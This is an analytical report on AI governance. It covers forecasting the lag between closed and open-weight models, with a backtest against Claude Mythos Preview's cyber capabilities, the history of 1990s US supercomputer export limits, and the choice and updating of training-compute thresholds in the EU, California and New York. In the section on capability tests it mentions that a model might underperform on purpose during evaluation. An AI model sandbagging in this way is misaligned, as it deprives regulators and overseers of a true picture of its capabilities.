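Recent trends show little sign of convergence on scales without an upper limit. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its ECI index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before then. In cybersecurity, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. The gap between open-weight and closed models has not shrunk steadily either, according to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

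| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Best closed model at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (142.7) | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3-pro (147.5) | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 |

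This is an imperfect test, because the companies behind these models have large budgets that have presumably grown, while the theory assumes a fixed budget. Models small enough to run on a home graphics card come a little closer to that assumption. Their gap to the frontier has also widened, from 7.6 points for Google's Gemma 2 27B in June 2024 to 11.8 for Gemma 3 27B in March 2025 and 13.5 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B in April 2026.

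This evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim about loss and exam scores. GLM-5.2 scored nearly perfectly in school mathematics and poorly on the private PortBench, as Fogelson and colleagues would expect of an easy test and a hard one. But the "Meek Models" argument is a poor basis for predicting that the window for a new dangerous capability will be short, because short windows have so far come from well-funded companies publishing weights.

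### Forecasting a level or a lead

What to forecast depends on whether the harm is absolute or relative. For an absolute harm, such as a model guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, the forecast needs a date. Fogelson and colleagues add that once a model crosses the threshold for such a harm, further improvement may matter much less.

When a capability is used to compete, forecasters also have to estimate the size of the lead on that date. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where being slightly faster can be worth a great deal, and legal disputes, where a party has to beat the other side's argument. A developer with more compute can keep an advantage even when everyone has equally good models, because it can run more copies.

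Some cybersecurity risks depend mainly on what attackers can do, and others on how far defenders are ahead of them. An attacker with an exploit for an old flaw can break into a hospital that hasn't updated its software, however good the best defensive model is. When maintainers constantly scan and repair their software, the gap between their model and the attacker's matters more. A forecast for cyber policy should therefore state when attackers will reach a given level of capability and how far ahead defenders will be by then.

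A lead in ECI points can be converted into time by dividing it by the frontier's rate of progress. The rate needs to be recent because progress has sped up. The average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI found for early 2026 equals about seven months at 14 points a year, but would have equaled sixteen months at the older rate of 6.

### Steps in a forecast

1. Define the capability by a test that a later model can pass or fail, and name the group and the kind of access.
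2. Fix the start date. The announcement is usually the earliest date that outsiders know.
3. Estimate a date for each route, and find the one most likely to come first.
4. Collect past waits for that route on the closest available measure, including those that haven't ended yet.
5. Adjust for ways in which the new case differs, and write down the size of each adjustment.
6. Give a median and a range with a probability attached, and record them before the outcome is known.

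The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Ignoring closed models that nobody has matched yet makes the typical wait look too short, because the slowest cases are still unmatched. An average lag also hides how much the waits vary, so a list of separate waits is better.

### A backtest with Claude Mythos Preview

A forecaster on 7 April 2026 might have asked when an open-weight model would approach Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws without human help. It made sense to focus on open-weight releases because several Chinese companies were regularly publishing strong models. Theft could have spread the capability sooner, but there was no record from which to estimate a date.

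AISI did not publish its cyber lags until July, so the forecaster would have had to use general ability instead. Epoch AI's scores give the following waits for closed models that led the index when they came out.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model to score as high | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.3 months |
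| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None before 7 April 2026 | More than 8 months |

The median is about seven and a half months, which points to late November 2026. The median may be slightly too short, because the table omits newer closed models that had been out for six months or less without a match.

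Six cases are too few to take the range directly from the table, especially as two open-weight models account for four of them. For the early end, the forecaster could use the three-month average lag that Epoch AI had published in October 2025 under its looser rule for a match. For the late end, the forecaster could reasonably assume that Mythos Preview was a full doubling ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Followers improving at AISI's February rate would need another 4.7 months to make up that doubling. Adding this to the longest completed wait gives 14 months.

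The forecast would then have been a 10% chance by early July 2026, a 50% chance by late November and a 90% chance by early June 2027, provided that no government restricts open-weight releases in the meantime. These percentages are a judgement, because no formula can derive an exact 80% range from six waits and two adjustments.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 4.7 months after the start date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution in April was justified. But Barry's independent comparison at Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mythos Preview was less than five months old when the weights came out, so GLM-5.3 had probably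 come close to it without matching it.

The outcome falls within the range but almost three months before the median. The cruder method of adding the three-month average to the start date gives 7 July, which is off by only seven weeks. Evidence from the summer might have made the forecast worse. A forecaster who relied on Kimi K3's poor ExploitBench result, which UK AISI and CAISI published in July, could easily have forecast a date in 2027. Z.ai reports, in figures reproduced by KIberblick, that GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks on another exploit benchmark within the two-hour limit, up from 29 for GLM-5.2.

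How good the forecast looks also depends on what counts as approaching Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open-weight models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had showcased. By that definition, the capability stayed restricted for almost no time. A strict definition would require an open-weight model to equal Mythos Preview at attacking whole networks. The first good evidence of that is AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performs comparably to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. That puts the lag at seven to eight months, almost exactly the median. A forecaster who chose the definition afterwards could make the forecast look either nearly perfect or completely wrong. Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks would have been a clearer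 target, because anyone with access to the same tasks could check whether a model had reached it.

### How much one success proves

One successful forecast would be very weak evidence that the forecasting method is good, even if the definition had been fixed in April. Suppose a good method's 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time, and a bad method's contain it only 50% of the time. Someone who initially thinks the method is equally likely to be good or bad should, after one success, raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%. Eight successes in ten independent forecasts would instead raise it to 87%.

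A range can also turn out to be correct just because it is wide. The one above covers eleven months, and a forecast of "some time in the next three years" would also have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped anyone plan. Comparing methods fairly requires a score that rewards ranges for being narrow as well as correct.

Another weakness of this backtest is that whoever constructs it already knows the answer. The rule for choosing past waits and the size of the adjustment for the jump both look reasonable, but so would other choices that give a median of five months or ten. The scores in the table date from September 2026, and Epoch AI revises them as new benchmark results come in, so a forecaster in April would have seen slightly different numbers.

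Kimi K3.1 Pro is a second test. Its weights appeared five months after Mythos 5, within both the same range of 3 to 14 months and the 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured by July. But the two cases aren't independent, because both depend on a few Chinese companies that were still willing to publish their best weights. A single change of policy could make the next wait much longer than any in the table. AISI cautioned in July that its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

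## Testing whether a compute limit can hold: the supercomputer export rules

The US export rules on supercomputers are the main precedent for compute thresholds in AI. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, and the government kept raising the threshold as ordinary machines caught up. The rules led to a simple test of whether a limit can work, which still applies to new proposals.

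### From a list of machines to a single number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study funded by the US government, recounts that officials at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS and required safeguards for exports of computers rated at or above it. The safeguards could include 24-hour surveillance and software that recorded what the machine was doing.

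MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the branch of the US Commerce Department that ran the controls, sets out how exporters calculate it. They work out how fast each processor does basic arithmetic, adjust for the length of the numbers it handles, and combine the results for all the processors into one figure. One MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations per second, so 1,000 MTOPS is about a gigaflop/s.

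Exporters could calculate a machine's rating from its hardware specifications without running any software, which made the rule easy to apply. But the rating ignored memory size and took little account of the connections between processors, so two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in what they could do.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by how likely they were to misuse a fast computer or pass it on. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set the limits above which a sale needed a licence.

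| Tier | Examples | Limit in MTOPS, January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | None |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Sales essentially prohibited |

### The test: a lower and an upper bound

Goodman and colleagues argue that export limits make sense only if important military work needs a fast computer, some hostile country can do that work, and governments have a practical way to control the machines.

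They turn these conditions into two numbers. The lower bound is the power of the fastest machine that is too widespread to control. The upper bound is the power needed for important military uses that machines at the lower bound can't handle. A limit below the lower bound restricts machines that buyers can get anyway, while a limit above the upper bound lets through the machines that those uses need. If the lower bound has passed the upper one, no limit can keep those machines from buyers.

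No sharp line separates controllable machines from the rest, so Goodman and colleagues looked at a machine's size, age and entry-level price, how many were sold, whether dealers sold them, and how easily owners could upgrade them. Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

Silicon Graphics' multiprocessor computers were among the hardest to control. An owner could buy a two-processor version for $128,000 and turn it into the 18-processor version, which cost $1.2 million, by plugging in more boards without the maker knowing. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model can no longer be controlled two years after it first ships, by which time a second-hand market has developed.

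For the upper bound, they reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed some of the engineers. They asked for the least powerful computer that would do the job, which is often much less powerful than the one in use. Engineers found this hard to answer because they nearly always wanted a faster machine, but many of the answers were low. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), mentions that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

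Two notable groups of uses were above the lower bound. Research such as developing acoustic sensors started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and military operations such as detailed weather forecasting started at about 10,000 MTOPS.

| MTOPS | Mid-1995 | 1996 | 1997 | End of the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 4,200 | 4,800 | 7,600 | Above 16,000 |
| Room for a limit that protects research uses (7,000) | 2,800 | 2,200 | None | None |
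| Room for a limit that protects military operations (10,000) | 5,800 | 5,200 | 2,400 | None |

In mid-1995, any limit between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore have passed the test. Goodman and colleagues observe that raising the limit from 4,000 to 7,000 would give up very few additional military uses, and that the higher limit would last longer.

How long a limit lasts follows from the same kind of formula as the hardware lag:

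years = ln(limit / lower bound) / ln(yearly growth of the lower bound)

The projected lower bound grew from 4,200 to 7,600 in two years, or about 1.35 times a year. At that rate, a limit of 7,000 would last ln(7,000 / 4,200) / ln(1.35) = 1.7 years from mid-1995, and a limit of 10,000 would last 2.9 years. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months.

The government accepted the study's reasoning but did not keep to the timetable. It chose 7,000 MTOPS because it expected machines of that speed to be widely available within two years, and 10,000 because many strategic uses began at that level. It wanted the policy to remain effective for 18 to 24 months, but the next increase came after 43 months. By the study's projection, exporters spent more than two years of that period applying for licences to sell machines whose spread could not be controlled.

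The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers failed the test from the start because it was less than half the lower bound. It could still stop an American company from knowingly supplying a weapons laboratory, but it could not keep machines above the limit out of the country.

### How the limits rose

Later rules repeatedly raised the limits for Tier 3. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) published the first increase, followed by *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). McLoughlin and Fergusson give the remaining limits. Most of the hardware figures for 1999 to 2001 come from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress.

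| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary hardware at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded the limit by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 172 for a workstation processor (1995) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | 4,800 for the fastest widespread multiprocessor |
| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | 70,000 for a large cluster of ordinary parts |
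| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | 3,000–4,000 for the fastest mass-market processor (August) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6,100 for the next processor, due that autumn |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 26,000 for a machine with eight processors |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 6,500 for one Itanium processor |

The dates before 2001 are a mix of announcement dates and effective dates, and the first two limits are definitions of a supercomputer rather than limits for Tier 3 countries. In 1994, selling a computer above just 260 MTOPS to some destinations required a licence.

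The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling every year. The slowest machine on the TOP500 list improved at a similar rate, by a factor of 1.91 a year.

From 1994 on, no single desktop processor in the table reached the limit in force at the time, but small groups of them did. Five of the processors due in autumn 2000 together exceeded 28,000 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 Itanium processors reached about 190,000. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so 16 to 32 of them together reached the limit.

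The procedure also slowed updates to the limit. Under the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that level only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. If machines doubled in speed each year, they would get about 40% faster during the wait.

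### What the government never measured

The act required each justification to cover which computers other countries could supply, what military uses the newly permitted machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the president's report of August 2000 mentioned only 22 of 172 known military uses at up to 28,000 MTOPS and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. Of the 172 uses, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the newly permitted range.

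The list of 172 uses came from the 1998 successor to the Stanford study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which applied the same test. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer warned that a program run on a machine of a given speed might also run on a slower one, so the list overstates what a limit could protect. They also could not determine which countries could exploit fast computers, because the US government gave them too little information.

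GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already reported that the government did not know what level of computer performance particular countries might use for purposes other than nuclear weapons. The government kept raising the limit anyway. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged the increase to 85,000 MTOPS inadequately justified, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the case for 190,000 focused on what computers were available.

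The government kept updating the test's lower bound and used it to set the limits, but never properly established the upper bound. It could therefore show that raising the limit was unavoidable, but not that the limit still protected anything.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

Goodman and colleagues knew in 1995 that nobody could control clusters of ordinary computers, but they left clusters out of the lower bound. The networks of the time were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine, so clusters worked well mainly on problems that split into nearly independent parts, such as image analysis. They were less suited to weather forecasting, which needs constant communication between processors.

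By May 1999, advisers to the Commerce Department had reported that clusters of readily available components reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the export limit the government set the following year. GAO concluded that the whole system of export limits was ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to build clusters, but that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without the software that came with a commercial supercomputer, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

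If counting clusters doubles the lower bound, then by the formula every limit lasts ln(2) / ln(1.35) = 2.3 years less. The limit of 10,000 MTOPS would have lasted about seven months from mid-1995, instead of nearly three years. The longer figure is more realistic for uses that need tightly connected processors, but it is far too long for image analysis.

### The new formula of 2006

By 2001, few people still defended MTOPS. GAO and two expert panels wanted to drop it. President Clinton supported ending the computer controls altogether but kept them because the 1998 act required them. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology, agreed to replace MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts 64-bit additions and multiplications and is expressed in "weighted teraflops".

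The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added the measure to American rules that April. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the president justified the measure by saying it better separated special-order supercomputers from commercial systems. It was also easier to calculate. But the rule still compared one machine's speed with a fixed number, so someone had to keep raising that number. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a later American rule that made another increase, agreed in December 2009.

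### Did the limits fail or buy time?

It is easy to argue that the export rules failed, because ordinary computers overtook one limit after another and determined buyers got around the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement, and a Sun computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In India, foreign supercomputers were expensive and heavily restricted, so local engineers built their own, called Param, from commercially available processors. By the mid-1990s they had installed more than 30 in India and abroad.

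But keeping China and Russia at the computing power of 1992 was never realistic. It is fairer to judge the rules by whether they still covered the fastest machines, and for a long time they did. The January 2001 limit equaled a peak speed of about 85 gigaflop/s. The slowest machine on the TOP500 list that June ran Linpack at 67.8 gigaflop/s, which implies a peak of about 100 if it was as efficient as the average machine. So even after all the increases, the limit still covered roughly the 500 fastest computers in the world.

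Large machines were also easier to trace. The Sun computer went back to the United States, and Russia moved the IBM machines to a civilian centre after two years of negotiations, but nobody could have recovered a few dozen desktop computers that way.

Some of the technical lead was also real. India's Param 8600 had a peak speed of 1.5 gigaflop/s in 1992, while the CM-5 ran Linpack about 40 times faster a year later. How much of that gap came from export controls is unclear, because India, China and Russia also had weak electronics industries.

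The evidence supports at most the claim that the limits delayed a minority of military uses by a few years. On the 1995 figures, a country that needed 10,000 MTOPS in one tightly connected machine had to wait about three years for uncontrollable hardware to reach that performance. A large share of the uses in the Stanford study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so the limits did not delay them. These uses included designing a first nuclear weapon, which Goodman and colleagues thought computer controls would hardly affect.

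Even this benefit had probably shrunk by 2006, because the government had left the limit at 190,000 MTOPS for four years. If the speed of the slowest machine on the TOP500 list kept growing at its usual rate, it was about nine times the limit by then. The rule covered many more machines than the few hundred fastest, including some that a modest cluster could match.

### What carries over to AI chips

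By the Stanford criteria, a single AI chip is about as hard to control as a 1990s workstation. It is small, costs far less than a supercomputer and is one of millions. A frontier data centre is much easier to control, because its owner could hardly hide it or resell it unnoticed.

Concentrated production is another advantage of current chip export controls, which rely on TSMC making most of the advanced AI chips. In the 1990s, by contrast, several American companies sold processors by the million for personal computers and workstations, and supercomputer builders abroad used the same ones.

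Clustering, once a way around the rules, is now the normal way to build a frontier machine. A limit on the speed of one chip is therefore a poor guide to what a buyer can train with thousands of them. Fast connections still matter, as they did in 1995, so the links between chips are worth measuring too.

The 2006 formula would also measure the wrong operations, because it counts 64-bit arithmetic and AI training mostly uses less precise numbers. A limit based on it could restrict a weather computer but miss a machine better suited to AI.

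The upper bound is harder to set for AI than it was for military computing. A missile detection system is useless if its answer comes an hour late, so it needs a computer with a firm minimum speed. A training run on a slower machine takes longer, and a patient developer might accept the delay.

The upper bound also falls faster in AI. Goodman and colleagues expected better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for a given military task only gradually, but algorithmic progress in AI may cut the requirement by a factor of 3 a year. Suppose a dangerous capability needs ten times the level of computing power that is too widespread to control, and that this level grows by a factor of 1.37 a year. The gap would close in 7.3 years if the requirement stayed fixed, but in 1.6 years if it also fell by a factor of 3 a year.

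## Choosing a compute threshold for AI training and keeping it current

The export rules covered machines above a certain speed. Most AI rules instead cover training runs above a certain total number of operations, so a developer can't avoid them by using slower chips for longer. Above the threshold, a developer may have to report a model or test it, and the strictest proposals would forbid training it.

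A training threshold lets a government select models before anyone knows what they can do. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, using the planned size of the model and the amount of data, whereas a capability test requires a finished model. A thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips at full speed would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size would cost roughly $7 million at 2024 rental prices, and a run of 10²⁶ operations roughly $70 million.

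### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
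| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish transparency reports, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Register, publish safety protocols, report incidents |

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

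The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and several governments want to change it. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

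California's law has two tiers, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from their internal use of models.

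New York originally paired the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version instead adopted California's definition of a covered model. The governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the state opened its registration portal in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

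### More models cross a fixed threshold each year

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, two of them with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it goes into training models for release. They divide that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

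| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Models above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The method reproduces the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is a weak check because Kumar and Manning fitted it to data that include those years. Their database contains only notable models, which probably makes the forecasts too low. But no regulator will have to deal with all of these models, since some will never be on sale in its territory, and one company may account for several of them.

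The forecasts give a rough idea of how long a higher threshold would keep the number of covered models down. If the EU had raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026, the number of models above it would have dropped from 77 to 24. Two years later, the number would be back up to 81.

As chips get cheaper, smaller developers will also be able to cross the threshold. If a run of 10²⁵ operations cost $7 million in 2024 and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.37 a year, the same run will cost $1 million after ln(7) / ln(1.37) = 6.2 years, in about 2030. Better algorithms don't affect this date, because the threshold is set in operations, not results. By that time, a university laboratory could have to give the Commission a risk assessment for a model far behind the frontier.

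### A fixed danger slips below the threshold

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of *C*₀ operations, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, a developer needs only *C*₀ / *a*ᵗ operations. For a capability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations, the compute needed in later years depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

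| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |

If the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability falls 3-fold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. Chips also get cheaper over that period, so a training run that cost $70 million at the start would cost about $1 million at the end. A small laboratory could then train a model with that capability and stay below both the Californian and the European threshold.

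The compute needed to match GPT-4's performance has probably already fallen below the EU's threshold in this way. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that outsiders estimate took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The stronger DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3 × 10²⁴, if its chips ran at a third of their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, eight months before the EU's duties for models above the threshold began. GPT-4 did not turn out to be especially dangerous, so the gap did little harm in this case.

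No single adjustment fixes both problems. Raising the threshold relieves small developers but lets more capable models through, and lowering it does the reverse.

### Four ways to set the number

An invented example shows how far apart the options are. A government starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ when the largest training run is 10²⁷. The largest run then grows fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler give.

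| Rule | Threshold after three years | Aim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 10²⁶ | Keeping a register of large models |
| Rises with price-performance, 1.37 times a year | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Exempting training runs below a given cost |
| Stays at a tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | Examining the newest models with a limited staff |
| Falls with algorithmic progress, 3 times a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Keeping a known danger covered |

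After three years, the highest threshold is more than 1,700 times the lowest, so a legislature has to decide what the threshold is for before it can say what "keeping it current" means.

A fixed threshold lets developers know years ahead whether a planned model will be covered. It works best when the duty is light enough that covering too many models does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for registration on these grounds. Registering a harmless model wastes a little of the developer's time, while a government without a register may not know that a dangerous model exists. The paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis, and criteria that can change, before a government uses a threshold to restrict deployment.

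Tying the threshold to the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest from 2025 to 2028, although their ranges run from 6 to 35. The threshold also follows the frontier, where the performance effect makes new capabilities most likely to appear first. But a developer needs to know before training whether the rule will apply, and the threshold could change if a rival announces a much larger model in the meantime. Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator could fix the reference point at the start of each quarter.

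A relative threshold is a bad choice for a danger that doesn't depend on who is ahead. Suppose the 10²⁷ run in the example produces a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Three years later, any developer could repeat that run with no algorithmic improvement and still be well below the threshold.

The threshold has to fall to keep covering that capability, and it soon reaches developers that no regulator has the staff to supervise. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at preventing the harm, for example by patching software faster, the capability becomes less risky and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. That makes sense, but the regulator would have to measure how well the defences are working.

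Existing laws lean towards following the frontier. The EU Act defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler interpret as a moving target. California requires a yearly review to keep its definition on models at the frontier. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), links this review to the risk of covering more and more developers. This approach leaves out models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier, and the legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that these may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

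The EU's instructions for updating its threshold are less clear. The Commission is supposed to consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient hardware lets more developers afford to cross the threshold, but doesn't change how dangerous a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is. It can justify raising the threshold to save work, but that means accepting more risk. Algorithmic improvements do change the risk, and are a reason to lower the threshold.

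The procedure for updating a threshold matters as much as the formula for setting it. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators check the threshold at least every couple of months. The EU's threshold is now about three years old, nearly as old as the 1996 US supercomputer limit was when officials finally raised it.

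### Capability, spending and company size

Heim and Koessler agree that tests of what a model can do track risk better than compute does, but they list several reasons for regulators not to start with them. The tests come after training, when someone could already have stolen the weights. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A company could choose tests that its model fails, or a model might underperform on purpose, and no test can prove that a capability is absent. Capability tests suit the later decision about which safeguards a model needs, when there is time to run many of them.

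A spending threshold, like the one New York dropped, automatically exempts larger training runs as chips improve. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million paid for 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024. With price-performance growing by a factor of 1.37 a year, it pays for about 3 × 10²⁶ in December 2026. The original law would then have exempted a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which the final version covers. Spending is a fair guide to whether a developer can afford to comply, but it is harder to verify than a count of operations because a company that owns its chips can value an hour of chip use in different ways.

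A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies heavy paperwork. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger, since a start-up with rich investors can train a very large model before it has many customers. California limits this problem by using revenue only for the heavier duties, so a start-up that crosses 10²⁶ operations must still report incidents. The number of users, another EU criterion, is a good way to find models whose failure would affect many people, but nobody knows it before release.

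### Is compute a good enough guide to risk?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the most thorough critique of these thresholds. Hooker, who then headed the research group Cohere For AI, calls them shortsighted and likely to fail, and objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number.

Part of the evidence is the improvement of small models. In about two years, the best score on a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. The comparison is weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest, because the laws count operations. Falcon took only about five times as much training compute, since it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion.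 A threshold set between the two would still cover Falcon and miss the better model.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which capabilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws, often based on fewer than 100 models, predict a model's error at guessing the next word much better than its performance on particular tasks. For example, the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 2023 order's biological threshold sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

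Other objections concern how compute is counted. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer might count the compute used to train the whole network or only the parts in use. A product may combine several models that are each below the threshold. Two models with the same training compute also count as equally risky even if only one of them has had safety training.

Hooker wants governments to rank each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5–10%, rather than use a fixed threshold. The EU similarly defines poverty as an income below 60% of the median, so the poverty line rises with the median.

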